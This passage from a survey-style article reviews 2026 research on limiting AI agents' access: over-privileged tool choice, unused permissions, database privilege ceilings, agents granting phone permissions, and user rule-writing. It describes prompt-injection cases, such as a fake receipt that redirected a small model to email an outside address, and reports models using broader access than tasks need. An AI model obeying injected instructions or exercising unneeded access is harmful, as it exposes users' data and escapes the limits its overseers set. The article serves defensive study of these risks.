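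The order of events matters too. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) point out in *ToolGuardian* that network access may be fine for a weather query but unsafe once the agent has read sensitive files. Only a check made during the task can account for the user's request and what the agent has already done.

### More access than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of over-privilege to individual tool choices. Suppose a user asks about an appointment. One tool reads only the calendar, and another searches the whole workspace, including email and files. Both would find the answer, but an agent that picks the second is using more access than the task needs, even if the user has authorised both.

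The ToolPrivBench benchmark has 544 tasks, each with six simulated tools. Three tools have modest privileges and three have much broader ones, but any of the six can complete the task. The first call to each modest tool fails with a temporary error. A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent uses a broad tool before it has tried all the modest ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failed calls made models more likely to use broad tools. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one modest tool and in 35 after trying two. Newer models have replaced these, so the exact rates may not describe current agents.

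### Granted, reachable, needed and exercised

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, distinguish several kinds of access that the word "permission" tends to blur. At each step t of a task, there are four sets:

- Gₜ is the access that someone has explicitly granted.
- Aₜ is the access the agent could use at that moment, by whatever route. This is its reachable access.
- Nₜ is the least access that the current step needs.
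- Xₜ is the access the agent actually exercises.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free hour on Thursday and draft a message proposing it to a colleague. The user has granted permission to read and edit the calendar, create drafts and send mail. The agent also has a shell on a computer with a saved login for the user's online files, so it can read those files, although nobody meant it to.

| | Step 1: read the calendar | Step 2: draft the message |
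|---|---|---|
| Granted | Read calendar, edit calendar, create drafts, send mail | The same four |
| Reachable | The same four, plus read files | The same five |
| Needed now | Read calendar | Create drafts |
| Exercised | Read calendar | Create drafts |

The excess at each step is Aₜ \ Nₜ, the access the agent can reach but does not need. Here it contains four permissions at both steps. A log of the agent's calls would not show this excess, because the agent used exactly the permissions it needed. But if a calendar entry contained a hidden instruction to email the user's files to a stranger, the agent would have the access to do so.

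Even without an attacker, the agent could mistakenly send the message instead of drafting it. Sending would then be in Xₜ but not in Nₜ. A check based only on whether the user had granted permission to send mail would allow the message.

### Access left open after its last use

Yu and colleagues measure exposure by adding up the excess over all steps:

exposure = Σ |Aₜ \ Nₜ|

In the calendar example, the exposure is 4 + 4 = 8. If the agent had only the two permissions the task needs, but held both throughout, the exposure would be 2, because the agent would have permission to create drafts one step too early and keep permission to read the calendar one step too long. If the agent received each permission when it first needed it and then kept it, the exposure would be 1. If each permission also expired at the end of its step, the exposure would be 0.

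The researchers applied the same count to 12 workflows that they had written for storage, communication and cloud services. These are the averages:

| How the agent gets access | Open too early | Left open after last use | Never needed | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for the whole task | 13 | 13 | 91.3 | 117.3 |
| What the task needs, for the whole task | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
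| Each permission from first use onward | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect list of the permissions a task needs would only move an agent from the first row to the second. That removes most of the exposure, but the access left open after its last use can be reduced only by revoking permissions while the agent works.

The figures follow from how the researchers built the workflows. Each step needs one new permission, so a workflow with n steps leaves n(n − 1)/2 units of access open after use. That averages 13 if the workflows are evenly spread between four and seven steps. The table is therefore a good illustration of the measure, but it doesn't show how much unused access real agents carry.

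A small experiment tested whether leftover access can do harm. Qwen2 7B, an old and small language model, had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. In 12 of the 24 runs, the model then received a fake delivery receipt with an instruction to send a second message to an outside address. It tried to send that message all 12 times. The second message went out in all nine runs where permission to send was still open, and in none of the three where it had expired. The model finished its real task every time.

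The expiring permissions had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers had specified in advance what each step needed. They also benefited from the timing of the test. The system checked the kind of action but not the recipient, so an instruction that arrived before the approved message was sent might have redirected that message.

### What database servers ask for

An MCP server that connects an agent to a database can have more access than its job requires. The server usually logs in with one account, and the database checks whether that account's privileges allow each command, but not whether the command fits the server's job. If a server meant for sales reports uses an administrator's account and sends DROP TABLE, which deletes a whole table, the database will run the command.

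Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, looked for this mismatch in 254 public servers for SQL databases. They compared the privileges requested in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. They sorted both into three levels: reading data, changing data and administration.

For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions called for a higher privilege level than the code appeared to need. The instructions for 47 servers called for root, superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those servers contained only commands to read and insert data. One set of instructions recommended a superuser account for a program that reads three tables of metadata. Developers of Android apps also tend to request more permissions than they need. However, 81.5% may be an overestimate, because the comparison can't include commands that exist only at run time, and some tools run whatever SQL the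 model writes.

Their system, MAP, enforces a ceiling for each server. Whoever deploys the server assigns it one of the three levels. A small program in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then handles each database command in four steps:

1. It identifies the process that is sending the command.
2. It finds the first keyword of the SQL. SELECT counts as reading, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE as changing data, and anything else as administration.
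3. It compares that level with the server's ceiling.
4. If the command exceeds the ceiling, it refuses to send it, so the database never receives it.

MAP classified all 2,000 test queries correctly. The researchers got 123 of the 254 servers running and used static analysis to set each server's ceiling from the operations in its code. MAP enforced these ceilings and allowed the legitimate operations the researchers tried. In attack tests on some of these servers, MAP blocked commands above the ceiling even when the server held an administrator's password. Each query took 28 microseconds longer on average, and the median number of queries per second fell by 13.6%.

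The three levels are coarse. A read-only server can still read every table its account can open, and a server allowed to change data can delete every row. MAP also lets through database messages of types it doesn't support, which a compromised server might exploit. Still, MAP limits which commands a server can send to a database, which AgentBound's containers can't do even when they restrict the server to that one database.

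### Agents that click "Allow"

An agent that operates a phone may end up deciding which permissions to grant. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) describes an experiment with four models and 67 tasks in five Android apps. A permission pop-up appeared at the third step of each task. Each model did every task four times, once with a permission the task needed and three times with one it didn't, for 1,072 trials. As an example of an unneeded permission, the clock app might ask for the microphone while the agent was setting an alarm, so that the user could stop alarms by voice.

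The researchers also tried two additions to the models' instructions. One was a short reminder to ask whether the task really required the permission. The other was a checklist that ended with an order to deny anything not strictly necessary. Each cell shows the share of necessary permissions granted, followed by the share of unnecessary ones:

| Model | No guidance | Short reminder | Checklist |
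|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% / 69% | 94% / 23% | 32% / 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% / 56% | 93% / 18% | 53% / 1.5% |
| Doubao | 74% / 27% | 68% / 16% | 28% / 0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68% / 26% | 35% / 3% | 16% / 0% |

The reminder worked well for Gemini and Qwen, which still granted over 90% of the necessary permissions, but it also halved GPT-5's necessary grants. The checklist stopped nearly all unnecessary grants but also most of the necessary ones, so many alarms would not have rung. Part of GPT-5's low score comes from a doubtful label, since the experts who checked the scenarios disagreed about whether looking up a contact requires access to the phone function.

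The task affected decisions even when it shouldn't have. In one pop-up, the calendar app requested the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes no sense for a calendar. The models granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task. They seem to have judged whether the app belonged to the task and paid little attention to the stated reason.

### Users who write their own rules

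*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people judge an agent's actions and whether setting rules in advance helps. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

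One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the actions that a language model sent them for review. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Design | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts per person |
|---|---|---|
| User decides every action | 60% | 18 |
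| Model reviews first | 54% | 10 |
| User writes rules | 40% | 10.9 |

The rules gave the weakest protection, mostly because they usually left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The "never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions, but also 11 necessary ones.

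Accurate detection doesn't help much if users approve the actions that are flagged. In the group with the model reviewer, the model passed all seven excessive actions on to the users, who still approved 46% of them.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned task didn't call for it, but a participant might have wanted the $12 travel insurance. Participants also had no real money at stake. The difference between writing rules and approving every action remained significant after statistical correction, but the difference between writing rules and using the model reviewer did not.

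In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest predicting users' decisions instead of asking for them. They argue that prompts at installation come too early, because nobody knows yet what data an agent will need, and that prompts during the task interrupt the automation people want. Their model, trained on the choices of 205 participants, predicted permission decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But the participants often granted too much or too little access, and a model that predicts people's choices will reproduce such mistakes.

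### A closed list is not an alarm

A closed tool list sets, before a task begins, which tools the agent may call. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes one that the company Enclawed built so that its agent could use Google's Gmail server. The list names a few tools for reading mail and writing drafts, such as search_threads and create_draft. Before each call, the agent's software checks the list and, if the tool's name isn't there, refuses the call before anything reaches the network. A malicious email might lead the model to request a tool that deletes all messages, but the request would fail.

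Metere, who works for Enclawed, had a language model invent 27,025 tool names to get past the list, and the software refused every one. An exact comparison of names should refuse them all, so the test mainly shows that the comparison works as intended.

A closed list of this kind blocks anything unfamiliar, whereas an ageing Drebin-style classifier tends to let new malware through. An attacker can't get past the list by adding harmless features, and it doesn't produce a stream of alarms, which matters when an agent makes thousands of calls a day. Its mistakes come from whoever wrote it, who may have made it so short that it stops useful work or so long that it protects very little.

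The list also can't show how the agent will use a permitted tool. For example, an agent allowed to search mail can search it for passwords. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes finer checks that also examine the details of a call. Progent applies conditions to each call, and ToolFence checks where sensitive values in a call came from. But these checks can block only the actions that pass through them. If a permitted tool runs a script, a check on tool calls may cover the command that starts the script but nothing the script does afterwards.

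A fixed list also does not adapt to the task. *Sapien* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each task before the agent starts work, using the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy then applies to every call. If the task is to count unread mail, the policy could forbid sending mail. However, the system would enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a sensible one, and a malicious tool's author could mislead the model through the documentation.

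### How much useful work gets blocked?

Strict checks can block forbidden calls without greatly reducing how many tasks agents complete. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a test on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. Without a guard, agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed something. With the guard, no forbidden call ran. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with a guard that gave feedback on each refusal, a difference small enough to be chance. When the guard refused calls without feedback, the rate fell to 68.9%, which is unlikely to be chance. The effect of the guard with feedback varied between models, from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5.

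*NOMOS* (2026) tests a rule that restricts actions on targets the agent found by reading, such as an account number in a document. How much the rule interferes with legitimate work depends heavily on the task. It suits banking, where the user has usually named the person to pay or has paid them before, though it also blocks a legitimate payment to an account printed on a bill. It interferes far more in a workplace chat. If a user asks the agent to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send it to the team, the agent has to follow a link it found in a message. Many attacks involve the same step, so the rule can't block them without also blocking the user's request.

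An operator can therefore roughly estimate in advance how much blocking new targets would disrupt legitimate tasks by asking how often users rely on the agent to find the recipient, link or account. Where that is common, it may be better to ask the user about new targets than to block them all. But some people will approve almost anything, as Yan's participants showed, so the agent should ask rarely and only about actions that would be hard to undo.

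### Giving a static score something to do

A static score can help determine how closely to control a tool, but it can't show whether a call fits the task. Ravindran and Deochake built a system that can reject a tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. A separate check then approves or blocks each call during the task.

The researchers tested the admission stage on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of them. Based on the tools' descriptions and behaviour in test runs, the logical rules rejected six of the malicious tools and restricted the other two, but also restricted all eight harmless tools. Adding static analysis of the source code led the rules to reject one more malicious tool, but also two harmless ones. One of these was an administrative tool that could run programs and capture the screen. It did have both abilities, but a package scan could not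 show that its users needed them.

The check on individual calls got all 20 test scenarios right. That is weak evidence, because the researchers designed the scenarios and the rules together.

With only 16 tools, the exact counts mean little, but they are a reason to reserve rejection for strong evidence of malice, such as code that steals keys. A tool that merely has broad access could run in a sandbox, without secrets or with a short list of permitted addresses. If its code is unreadable, or it combines credentials with network access, a person could review it before anyone uses it. Tools with no sensitive access could run without prompts, leaving users more attention for riskier calls.

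The agent can also use static information. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a short note to each tool description in ToolPrivBench, giving the tool's type of access and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. A language model had drafted these labels from the tool's name and description, the task's subject area and the type of risk. The notes cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format had no such effect.

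On most models, the notes alone mainly delayed the use of broad tools until narrower ones had failed. Combining the notes with an instruction to use the least access necessary worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. A malicious author could write false notes, so they have to come from a trusted scanner. The agent can also ignore them, so the limits have to be enforced by something it can't override.
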